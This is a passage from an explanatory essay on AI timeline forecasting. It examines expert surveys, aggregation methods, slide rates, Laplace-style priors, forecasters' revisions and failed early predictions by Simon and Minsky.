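| they can analyse the problem objectively | Partly. Researchers can measure test scores but disagree about what the scores imply. |
| they can break the problem into parts | Yes, but many predictors don't. |
| they commonly use decision aids | Explicit models exist, but a gut-feeling timeline doesn't use one. |

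Feedback matters most. A weather forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow knows by the next evening whether the forecast was right, and can make hundreds of forecasts a year. A researcher who says "fifty years" gets no such check, and may spend the wait becoming more respected for other work, which makes the next prediction sound more convincing without making it more accurate.

The conditions also explain why asking more experts may not help. Armstrong and Sotala argue that if people with the same training and experience reach opposite conclusions, the training and experience can't be producing those conclusions. Experts can do better by breaking the problem into parts and practising on related questions that resolve sooner.

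Missing feedback can explain why people keep giving a bad estimate, but not why the estimate is fifty years rather than five or five hundred. That number has to come from something else, such as the feeling of not knowing how to build AGI, or a sense of what will sound reasonable. All three explanations can therefore be true of the same person.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation implies that something different would make a person change the number. If people say "fifty years" because they can't see how to build AGI, learning how should shorten their timelines, and researchers inside the leading project should privately give earlier dates than equally senior researchers elsewhere. If reputation is the main cause, the same researcher should give different dates in private and in public. If the problem is a lack of feedback, a year of answering scored questions about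 AI should make people's later answers more accurate and consistent, even if they learn no secrets and face the same audience.

Alexander found in Asterisk that ChatGPT, released three months after the 2022 survey of AI researchers, could already do five of the survey's tasks, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. Survey answers aren't published under people's names, so fear of embarrassment is a poor explanation for that error. Yudkowsky's claim that people outside the leading group can't tell when something is about to happen seems to explain it much better. A lack of feedback could also explain it, since few of the researchers would have had much practice at predicting when AI would manage such tasks.

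Alexander also compared the dates that researchers gave in 2016 and 2022 for all 32 tasks. The predicted date for the median task moved three years later over those six years, a slide rate of 0.5. That is halfway between keeping the same date and repeating the same number of years. Habit may explain part of the movement, but some researchers could have had good reasons to push a date back.

The typical forecast on Metaculus moved the other way, and by early 2026 it was almost four decades earlier than it had been in 2020. People who use the site get regular scores on shorter questions, and most don't have a reputation in AI research to protect. The change fits the feedback explanation, but these forecasters had also watched AI improve a great deal, which should shorten anyone's timeline. Yudkowsky thought that many striking results might eventually lead even sceptics to say fifteen years,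 or ten, shortly before AGI arrived, while others kept objecting that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI can now do both, and people still disagree about how close AGI is.

The insiders' dates are harder to interpret. Staff at the leading companies know things that outsiders don't, so Yudkowsky's argument is a reason to take their short timelines seriously. But their employers benefit when investors believe those timelines. Readers can't tell how much each influence shaped a date given in public, so the comparison has to use private answers.

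One reader of Yudkowsky's essay, who helped to run surveys of AI researchers, suggested using a version of the panel question to ask them what they were confident AI would not achieve within a given number of years. Respondents would have time to think and wouldn't have to answer in front of Hassabis. Their answers could be checked within a few years, and any that proved wrong would be clear cases of underestimating AI.

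## Do survey answers change with the wording of the question?

Small changes in a question's wording can move the dates AI researchers give by decades. The evidence comes mainly from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the largest and longest-running survey of its kind, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. She and her colleagues gave randomly chosen groups of researchers different versions of nearly the same question to measure how much the wording mattered.

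### Who answered and what they predicted

For the first two editions, Grace and colleagues invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to everyone whose contact details they could find, about 20,000 people. About 15% took the survey, somewhat less than in 2016. The wider pool didn't seem to change the answers much.

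In the researchers' combined forecast, machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every task (HLMI) or every occupation better and more cheaply than people by the dates below.

| Edition | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2016 dates, from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, were about 45 and 122 years away. In December 2024, 1,580 researchers took part in the survey for AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

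### Every task or every occupation

The two dates in each row should be close together, but in each of these three editions the occupation date was more than sixty years later than the task date. Both questions set the same standard for the machines, exclude work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the occupation date should be no later than the task date.

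The gap between forecasts for AI doing every task and AI doing every occupation appears in the raw 2023 survey answers, before any curve fitting. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that when people were asked how likely each was within twenty years, the median answer was 30% for every task and 2% for every occupation. When they were asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answers were 20 years for every task and 70 years for every occupation.

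1,714 people answered the task question and a different 774 answered the occupation question, so no researcher necessarily contradicted themselves. But the team assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held nearly the same views. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) argued that the two dates contradict each other and called the survey "full of contradictions".

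### Naming a year or giving a probability

Researchers' answers about the same event also differ depending on whether they are asked for years or probabilities. Some named the year by which the event would reach a given probability, which AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing, while others gave the probability of the event by a given year, the fixed-years framing. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the második group gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead.

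In 2023, researchers who were asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50% likely gave a median answer of 20 years. Others were asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years. If the wording made no difference, about half of them should have put the chance within 20 years at 50% or more, but their median answer was 30%. Their median reached 50% only when the question was about 40 years.

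Grace and colleagues fitted curves to these answers and got a similar result. The curves reach a 50% chance after 17 years for people who named years and after 34 years for people who gave probabilities. Answers about single occupations differed in the same way. Researchers asked for the probability that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Among those asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

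Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. One possible cause of the gap is that naming a year presupposes that the event will happen. Someone who doubts it can give a low probability if asked for one, but if asked for a year can only give a very distant one. Some people apparently did this, as the mean wait for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was about 784,000 years, although the median was 70.

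### Turning the answers into one date

The gamma curve that Grace and colleagues fitted to each researcher's three answers has two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two of the points exactly but usually not all three. Adamczewski found that the third point sometimes had almost no effect on the curve. For example, one researcher gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The researchers never saw these curves, so they couldn't correct them.

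He replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through every point. This made the individual fits much better but hardly changed the combined result.

The method of averaging matters more. Grace and colleagues used the mean of everyone's probabilities. Suppose three researchers give probabilities of 1%, 5% and 90% that AI will arrive by a certain year. The mean is 32%, mostly because of the 90% answer, while the median is 5%. Adamczewski showed that using the median instead lowers the combined probability for early years and raises it for later ones, so the forecast is more concentrated in the years between.

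The mean can also hide a split between two camps. Many researchers gave a probability near zero that every occupation would be automated by 2080 or 2100, and many others gave one near 100%, so the average of around 50% is close to very few of their answers. Researchers who expected an extremely long wait also delay the date at which the mean reaches a high probability. By the original method, the chance of automating every occupation doesn't reach 80% until 2843, even though the median answer among researchers who named a year for a 90% chance was only 100 years away.

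Other ways of averaging have their own problems. The mean of the years is useless because a few answers in the millions swamp the rest. The geometric mean of the odds gives more weight to extreme probabilities. For predictions of 0.1% and 10%, it gives 1.0%, compared with an ordinary mean of about 5%. But many of the fitted curves come so close to 0% or 100% in a given year that a single curve can push the whole group's result to that extreme.

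Adamczewski preferred a forecast that combined the task and occupation questions, used the flexible curves and took the median. It put the 50% date at 2073. He had very little confidence that the median was the better average, and chose it partly because it gives the same result whether one averages years or probabilities. The 2023 survey therefore supports all of these dates:

| Event | Method | 50% date |
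|---|---|---|
| Every task | Researchers name years | 2040 |
| Every task | Researchers give probabilities | 2057 |
| Every task | Both formats, mean of probabilities | 2047 |
| Every occupation | Both formats, mean of probabilities | 2116 |
| Tasks and occupations combined | Both formats, median of probabilities | 2073 |

Even repeating the original method can change a date slightly. Adamczewski's version gave 2110 for every occupation instead of 2116. Grace and colleagues first reported the 2022 survey's date for every task as 2059, but it changed slightly after they cleaned the data further and made small changes to their code.

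### Did the researchers make the numbers up?

The gaps could mean that many researchers had no date in mind and came up with one when they had to answer. They could also mean that researchers took "tasks" and "occupations" to mean different things. Some evidence supports each explanation.

The difference between the two formats is the best evidence that respondents improvised their answers. Both groups saw the same definition of HLMI, so a different understanding of the event can't explain why one group's wait was twice as long as the other's. A researcher with a settled view could have answered either version consistently. The round numbers also suggest improvisation. In 2016 the median waits for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of automating every occupation were 50, 100 and 200 years. The combined figure of 122 years looks much more precise than the answers behind it.

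Differences in interpretation more plausibly explain the larger gap, between tasks and occupations. While testing the questions, Grace and colleagues had people take the survey and describe their thinking aloud. They suspect from these tests that some respondents thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or took full automation to mean that employers had actually replaced their workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues, specialists who had far more time to study the survey than its respondents did, also mistakenly describe the occupation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

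If many respondents read it that way, 2116 is partly a forecast about employers, laws and customers, so it can be much later than 2047 without contradicting it. Physical work looks like a weaker explanation for the gap, because most of the occupation group evidently weren't thinking of manual jobs. When the team asked them to name a job that would be among the last for machines to take over, the most common category was computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77), healthcare, management and the arts.

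The questions also differed in more than their definitions. Only the task question told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering, the occupation group had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be especially hard to automate. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon may give a later date for automating everything than someone who hasn't pictured any job, either because they have thought more carefully or because they now have the hardest cases in mind. In either case, if a few minutes of thinking about particular jobs can add decades to an answer, the answer wasn't very firm.

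Improvised answers probably explain much of the gap between formats, and both causes probably contribute to the gap between tasks and occupations. Finding out how much each contributes would require asking the same people both questions and having them explain any difference. Improvised answers can still be informative. A researcher who says "twenty years" for one event and "a hundred" for another may have a sound sense of which is harder, even if neither number came from a calculation.

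### Grace's defence of the survey

Critics of the survey have often focused on who answered it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Grace replies that its 15% response rate is normal or high for this kind of survey. The median rate in an analysis of 199 surveys was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%, and scientists tend to respond less often than other groups. A similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a 4% response rate.

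To avoid attracting only people with strong opinions, the team wrote to each researcher individually, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", paid people to take part and sent many reminders. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. The team showed most questions to only a fraction of the respondents, so some questions had few answers, and critics had assumed that most people skipped them. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

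Those figures cover people who dropped out, but not the 85% who never took part. If most of them expected a much later date, the true median would be later too, and the completed surveys wouldn't show it. Grace's team looked up personal details for a large number of non-respondents and compared them with respondents. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. People who did their first degree in Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate, and those who answered expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the combined date slightly earlier.

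Grace accepts that researchers who work on AI safety were probably more likely to respond. She puts a rough upper limit on their share at 10.3%, the proportion of respondents with a particular interest in the social impact of machines smarter than people. Leaving out everyone who had given the subject more than a little thought didn't change the median estimate of the risk of human extinction or something similarly bad. That is reassuring about the survey's best-known finding on risk, but researchers who worry about AI could still have different timelines from their colleagues.

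Non-response also can't explain the gaps caused by wording. The people who named years and the people who gave probabilities had all accepted the same invitation and were randomly assigned a version of the question. If too many optimists took part, both groups would have too many of them. A perfect response rate could have changed every date in the table and still left the two formats 17 years apart.

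Grace considers the dates rough estimates rather than reliable forecasts, and would prefer a trustworthy quantitative model wherever one exists. But she argues that governments can't avoid guessing about the future, since a decision to regulate a technology or speed it up depends on a guess. The guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of the official who has to decide. This is a good reason to ask researchers for their gut feelings, but it isn't a reason to think 2047 is more accurate than 2073.

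### What to quote instead of one date

The survey behind the claim "Experts expect human-level AI by 2047" also produced a date of 2116. The earlier date came from a question about tasks and the later one from a question about occupations. Grace and colleagues gave the two dates equal prominence, but Adamczewski found that people had reported the task date far more widely. Someone who wanted AI to sound distant could just as easily quote only the occupation date, which is also a real result.

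He recommends giving two points on the curve instead of one. His own summary is that the researchers thought it unlikely (20%) that machines would be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, but probable (80%) by 2103. This shows how uncertain they were, but it combines two questions that many respondents may have understood differently. If they did, the result isn't a forecast of either event. It is safer to report the questions separately, each with its 10% and 50% dates: 2027 and 2047 for every task, 2037 and 2116 for every occupation.

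The phrase "experts expect" also hides wide disagreement. In Adamczewski's combined forecast, a quarter of the researchers put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Many may not have realised how much they disagreed. When Grace and colleagues asked people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 44% answered "Not much".

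Comparisons between editions are more trustworthy than any single date, because the team kept the questions almost identical. If a format makes people answer ten years too late in every edition, the error largely cancels out in the comparison. The fall between 2022 and 2023 was also large enough to be visible despite the difference in formats. Asking for probabilities produced later dates in 2023, but even those answers implied a wait of 34 years for HLMI, compared with 37 years for both formats combined the year before.

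## Is it a mistake to keep giving the same number?

A researcher who said "fifty years" in 1996 and says it again in 2026 has moved the predicted date back by thirty years. The researcher may have learned nothing in between, but repeating the number can also be reasonable. For some kinds of event, the best estimate of the remaining wait stays the same every year until the event happens, and for others it grows. How the forecaster's probability of AI by a fixed date changes, and why, can help show whether the repeated number comes from habit or judgement.

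### How far the dates have moved

The slide rate is the change in a predicted date divided by the number of years between the two predictions. It is 1 for the researcher above, 0 for a date that holds still, and negative for one that moves earlier. The surveys of AI researchers give these figures:

| Forecast | Period | Change in the date | Slide rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 32 tasks | 2016 to 2022 | 3 years later | 0.5 |
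| Every task (HLMI) | 2016 to 2022 | 1 year earlier | −0.2 |
| Every occupation | 2016 to 2022 | 26 years later | 4.3 |
| Average of 32 tasks | 2022 to 2023 | 1 year earlier | −1 |
| Every task (HLMI) | 2022 to 2023 | 13 years earlier | −13 |
| Every occupation | 2022 to 2023 | 48 years earlier | −48 |

The first row comes from Scott Alexander's comparison in Asterisk, and the rest come from the surveys themselves. In the 2025 version of their paper, Grace and colleagues give the 2016 date for every occupation as 2136 instead of 2138, which would raise its slide rate to 4.7.

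None of the slide rates in the table is 1, as they all would be if researchers always put AI the same number of years away, as Platt's law claims. From 2016 to 2022 the predicted date for HLMI hardly moved, so the wait shrank by about as many years as had passed, which is what should happen when progress goes roughly as expected. ChatGPT came out a few months after the 2022 survey, and by the next survey the predicted date had moved thirteen years earlier. The year by which researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance moved much less, from 2029 to 2027.

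The answers about single tasks look more like habit. Alexander thinks researchers in 2016 put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium-sounding ones five to ten and hard-sounding ones about fifty, and did the same in 2022. His table only partly supports this. The predicted wait was exactly the same in both years for five of the 32 tasks, but some of the hardest tasks moved much closer. For example, researchers put proving a publishable mathematical theorem fifty years away in 2016 and fifteen in 2022.

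Many of the median answers in the table are round numbers. In 2016, the median for 15 of the 32 tasks was exactly ten years, and in 2022 the median for 16 of them was exactly five. Eight tasks went from "ten years" to "five years", which moved their dates by only one year, from 2026 to 2027. The slide rate of 0.5 therefore comes from combining tasks for which people repeated a round number with tasks for which they switched to a smaller one. It doesn't mean that a typical researcher pushes every date back by half a year per year.

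These rates describe groups whose members changed between surveys. Only 45 of the roughly 740 people who answered in 2022 had also answered in 2016, so the surveys can't show how often individual researchers repeat a number.

### When "fifty years" stays right

Suppose an event has the same chance of happening every year, as might be true of solving a problem that needs a single lucky insight. If the median wait is fifty years, the yearly chance p satisfies (1 − p)^50 = 0.5, so p is about 1.4%. After one year without the event, or three hundred, the yearly chance is still 1.4% and the median wait is still fifty years. A forecaster who knew this chance would be wrong to give a smaller number each year.

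If the chance is the same every year, an event forecast to take "fifty years" could still come soon. It has a 6.7% chance of happening within five years (1 − 0.5^(5/50)) and a 13% chance within ten. About 3% of such events would come as soon after the forecast as the Wright brothers' flight came after Wilbur's prediction.

Experts who were still saying "fifty years" just before a breakthrough did not necessarily make an error. If a forecaster says "fifty years" every January, the last answer before the event will be at least 49 years too late, even if the forecaster had the yearly chance of the event exactly right.

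A forecaster who says "fifty years" every year can also give dates that are too early. If the event takes eighty years, the first thirty or so answers are too early and the last fifty are too late. If it takes twenty years, all twenty answers are too late. For events with a constant chance of happening each year and a median wait of fifty years, an average of about 36 answers per event are too early and 36 are too late. The forecaster isn't biased, but people are more likely to remember the 36 late answers, which came just before the event.

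### When the wait should grow

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is a way to estimate an unknown chance, such as the yearly chance of inventing something new, from past successes and failures alone. It assumes that the chance is constant and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After n years without success, the rule puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(n + 2). The estimate keeps falling because each failure is evidence that the chance is low.

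After n years of failure, the probability of failing next year is (n + 1)/(n + 2), the year after that (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. Multiplying these gives the probability that the next m years all pass without success. Most terms cancel, leaving (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which equals one half when m is n + 1. So the median wait is eleven years after ten years of failure, and fifty years after forty-nine.

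*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, begins by applying this rule to AGI. Davidson counted from 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, so by the start of 2020 researchers had tried and failed for 64 years. The rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. The median wait is 65 years, until around 2085.

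Under Laplace's rule, the median date moves two years later for every year of failure, because one year passes and the median wait grows by another. This slide rate of 2 is higher than that of Platt's law. Someone who followed the rule would have said "fifty years" at the start of 2005 and "seventy-one years" at the start of 2026. By this standard, a researcher who said "fifty years" both times had become more optimistic.

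### Why 64 years of failure prove little

Davidson thought 20% was much too high. Laplace's rule gives an untried project a 50% chance of success in its first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurd for anything as ambitious as AGI. The figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long an attempt lasts. Counting each month as an attempt, instead of each year, raises the ten-year chance to 99%.

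He replaced the 50% first-year chance with one chosen by comparison with other projects. If that chance is 1/N and his other preferred settings are kept, then after n years of failure the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + n), and the median wait is N + n − 1 more years. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2.

Davidson's central choice for N was 300. He based it on several groups of similar cases, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and inventions that transformed work and society. He considered the arguments from all of these groups weak, and thought anything from 100 to 1,000 plausible.

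With N at 300, the 64 years of failure reduce the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. That figure is low almost entirely because of the starting assumption that AGI is hard. On Davidson's account, only someone who already expected AGI to take centuries can put much weight on the common argument that AI won't come soon because people have promised it since the 1950s and it never comes.

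A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the method, objected that a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning, let alone a probability, and called the whole approach useless. The objection to the wording is fair, but the same assumption can be restated in a way that is easier to judge. A first-year chance of 1/300 is equivalent to believing, in 1956, that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within 299 years. Most people could say whether 299 years seems too long or too short, though they would disagree by a lot, and the final answer depends more on this assumption than on any other.

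Counting attempts in years also ignores how much work goes into each one. When Davidson counted by growth in the total amount of AI research done, his estimate of the chance of success by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. When he counted by growth in the computing power used for the largest systems, it rose to 15%. Both quantities were growing fast and he expected that to continue, so he counted many more attempts in the next decade than in an ordinary one. If each increase in effort has a constant chance of success, and effort is growing faster than before, the wait in years should get shorter, so a constant chance of this kind doesn't justify repeating "fifty years".

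He estimated the overall chance of AGI at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, after weighing the different ways of counting and the possibility that AGI can't be built. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

Davidson described these as the probabilities of someone who had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much work people had put into AI and that AGI hadn't arrived. He deliberately left out evidence about what AI systems can do, and presented the result as a starting point to be updated with it. Anyone who has used a chatbot already has some of that evidence. A constant chance poorly describes a process that people can watch advancing. If AGI needs a long series of steps, the expected wait should shrink as researchers complete them.

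### A test that separates habit from judgement

We can't use the slide rate to tell a good forecaster from a bad one, because the right rate may be 0, 1 or 2, depending on the process. A better test uses the probability that the event will happen by a fixed date, such as 2076. This probability should change when evidence arrives, but the forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way it will move on average, because someone who expects to be more confident next year already has a reason to be more confident today.

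The forecaster who assumes a constant yearly chance passes this test. In 2026 they give a 50% chance that the event will happen by 2076. A year later, if it hasn't happened, they give 49.3%. This small fall was almost certain, but there was also a 1.4% chance that the event would happen during the year, raising the probability to 100%. Weighted by how likely they are, the two changes cancel exactly. However, the median date was almost certain to move a year later, so a predictable change in the date isn't a sign of error.

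Someone who counts steps can give the same answers and still fail the test. Suppose a researcher predicts that AGI will take forty years because it needs forty more steps. Twenty years later, twenty of those steps are done, but twenty new obstacles have turned up, so the researcher says "forty years" again. This is bad luck if it happens once, but if it happens every time, the researcher should have learned to expect new obstacles and allowed for them from the start.

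A forecaster can pass the test while moving more often in one direction than the other. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that AI systems will keep improving as companies use more computing power. The forecaster gives AGI by 2040 a 50% chance if they do and a 10% chance if they don't, so the overall probability is 42%. It rises by 8 points if the next result confirms the trend and falls by 32 if the trend fails. If each rise is as likely as this one, four in a row would happen about 41% of the time, so the run would be no evidence of bias. Four straight rises are more suspicious when each fall would have been just as large, because a careful forecaster would then see them only about 6% of the time.

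Forecasters on Metaculus argued about this in 2022. One question on the site was when an AI would pass a Turing test, do well on a school exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. According to Asterisk, the typical answer started at 2055, dropped to 2033 after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, gradually rose most of the way back, and dropped again around April 2022, when Google published a paper on PaLM, a larger model. Alexander complained that users had added fifteen years back "for approximately no reason" and then changed their minds over papers that confirmed what most people already thought.

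The second complaint is weaker than the first. One user correctly replied that even predictable results remove uncertainty, as the example of the forecaster who was 80% sure shows. But a result that everyone expected should change a forecast only slightly, and this change was large. The rise in between is harder to defend, since a date that comes forward by twenty years and then goes back by fifteen suggests that the first move was too big. Still, one reversal can happen to a careful forecaster. Habitual overreaction would produce many reversals, and other users could then have predicted the next one.

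Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, offered another explanation. He wrote that people sometimes change a forecast because they have thought harder about it, and that a striking event often prompts them to. He hadn't forecast on that question for two years before he returned to it that spring. When many people leave old answers unchanged and then reconsider all at once, the group's forecast jumps even though the latest news was minor.

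### A panel asked the same question twice

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI every month. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, it asked how large an effect AI would have on society by 2040. The answers suit the test well because the date was the same both times.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. Panellists used a scale that puts credit cards, a "technology of the decade", at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9, and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it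 by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

Both groups changed their forecasts, but superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts and ended up close to them. This is what we would expect if superforecasters had started with less information about AI and then received more. But we can't tell from one revision whether the next was predictable. If the averages rise again in each of the next few rounds, the panel will have been reacting too slowly, and its members could have predicted the later increases.

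There is some reason to suspect that repeating the same number is a mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that nearly every group except the heads of AI companies had expected too little. Forecasters who know this should already have adjusted their probabilities. But all the forecasts were scored against the same eighteen months, so the errors may reflect one large shared surprise more than a lasting bias.

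The 2026 round also produced a median date of 2050 for AGI. The institute gives no earlier date to compare it with, so we can't treat it as a revised forecast or calculate a slide rate. The date also assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which experts gave an 80% chance. AGI here means a commercial system that can outperform a professional who is better than about 90% of their peers, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, rising to 50% around 2057.

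### Individuals who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even longer, but no longer thought so. His old estimate was a typical gut-feeling timeline, and he was right to drop it after seeing what the new language models could do. But he gave a range of years without a probability, so nobody can calculate how much more likely he came to think such AI was by any particular date.

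The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has left a better record. In July 2025 he suggested a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast, which had interviewed him. He says that in early 2026 he would probably still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published that November, he wrote that he now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly by 2027. Such AI would count as AGI by most definitions, so his estimated chance of AGI by 2040 must have risen well above 60%.

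Patel lists the evidence that changed his mind, so readers can check it. His list includes the share of research and development at the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to more than 26% in August. He also cites an outside assessment by the evaluation group METR, which found that Anthropic was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

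Mathematics was the most important case. In about two years, AI went from struggling with school competitions to solving famous open problems. Patel argues that much of AI research is similar, because researchers can try many ideas and measure which ones work. He therefore expects AI to take over AI research within a couple of years, and rapid progress in everything else to follow.

Patel still holds the main reason for his old view. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he spent a year and a half arguing that models' poor ability to learn makes them less productive, and he still thinks it "totally wrong" to expect current systems to automate all office work. He has changed his estimate of how much AI can do despite that weakness. This is a better sign than a simple change of mood, because he can say which part of his argument changed.

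His revision may still be too large or too late. He attributes it to months of debate as well as new results, and some of the progress in mathematics was visible before he changed his mind. Public reversals are also an unrepresentative sample, because someone who sees the same evidence and moves a date by only six months usually doesn't write an essay about it.

People who publish explicit models leave a more regular record. Kokotajlo now works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) listed their reasons for an earlier date and reminded readers that they had promised to move their forecast later as well as earlier.

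### A long timeline kept with reasons

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has been one of the best-known defenders of longer timelines. He discussed them with Tamay Besiroglu in a 2025 podcast episode, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. They argued that the Industrial Revolution needed simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as more horsepower. They likewise expected very capable AI to be only one part of a much larger change in the economy.

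By November 2026 Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, as he told Patel in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). That is fourteen years away, less than half the wait in the earlier episode title. An episode title isn't a dated forecast, and AGI and full automation are different events, so the two numbers can't be used to calculate how fast his predicted date has moved. But he evidently doesn't say "thirty years" out of habit.

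Erdil and Kokotajlo, who took part in the same discussion, disagree mainly about whether AI could improve itself very quickly without more computer chips. In this scenario, better AI finds ways to get more out of the same computing power, which produces even better AI, and the loop continues until ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20% chance of happening within three years because he thinks the evidence for it is too thin, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. If full automation had the same chance of arriving each year and a median arrival date of 2040, it would have about a 14% chance of arriving within three years, so a forecaster with Erdil's median should still take seriously the possibility that it arrives soon, as Erdil does.

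Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that a person can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still have a long timeline because they doubt that benchmark scores measure progress towards HLMI. It gives Erdil as an example. Higher scores are only weak evidence for someone with this view, so they can consistently keep the same timeline when scores rise. But they need to name some other observation that would change their estimate.

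Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online games shop, by the end of 2027. He also expects it to control robots well enough by then to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in the same year. If AI advances much further in 2027 than Erdil predicted and he keeps his median at 2040, he will need a new reason for it.

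## What do published predictions since the 1950s show?

Few people who predicted AI in earlier decades gave probabilities or later checked their dates, so most of the older evidence consists of single statements in lectures, books and magazines. The dates in the famous predictions were far too early, but those predictions are a small and unrepresentative sample. The best-known study of a larger sample contains a mistake in its most quoted result.

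### Early dates that failed

On 14 November 1957, the economist Herbert Simon gave the banquet speech at a meeting of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, his partner in writing some of the first AI programs, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition", as quoted by AGIRecord, a website that collects failed AI predictions. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, almost forty years after the speech.

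The speech also made a bigger claim, that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) judged that this was still some distance away after sixty years, but the claim can't be marked wrong because it gave no date.

The chess prediction mattered because many early researchers believed that a program good enough to play great chess would capture the core of human intelligence. Muehlhauser (2016) found this belief in a history of the field, which he cites in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* Deep Blue could play only chess, so even a correct prediction of when it would win would have been a poor guide to when AGI would arrive.

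Simon's best-known prediction is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, so its deadline was either 1980 or 1985. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because the same passage expects people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, if the machines' lead is larger in other jobs. The passage makes Simon's forecast about employment more cautious, but it barely weakens his forecast of what machines could do.

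An even more famous prediction may have been invented. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying this and later called the quotation made up. Darrach's article also misspells the name of the robot it is about and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". A researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach complained that Darrach described the robot hurrying between offices, though nobody had demonstrated it to him.

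Minsky later said that his real view at the time had been John McCarthy's, that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981, after the early hopes had faded. Better evidence is Minsky's own writing from 1967, where he said he was convinced that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is about thirty years, that prediction had failed by 1997. Without the *Life* quotation, Minsky seems less reckless, but his prediction was still decades too early.

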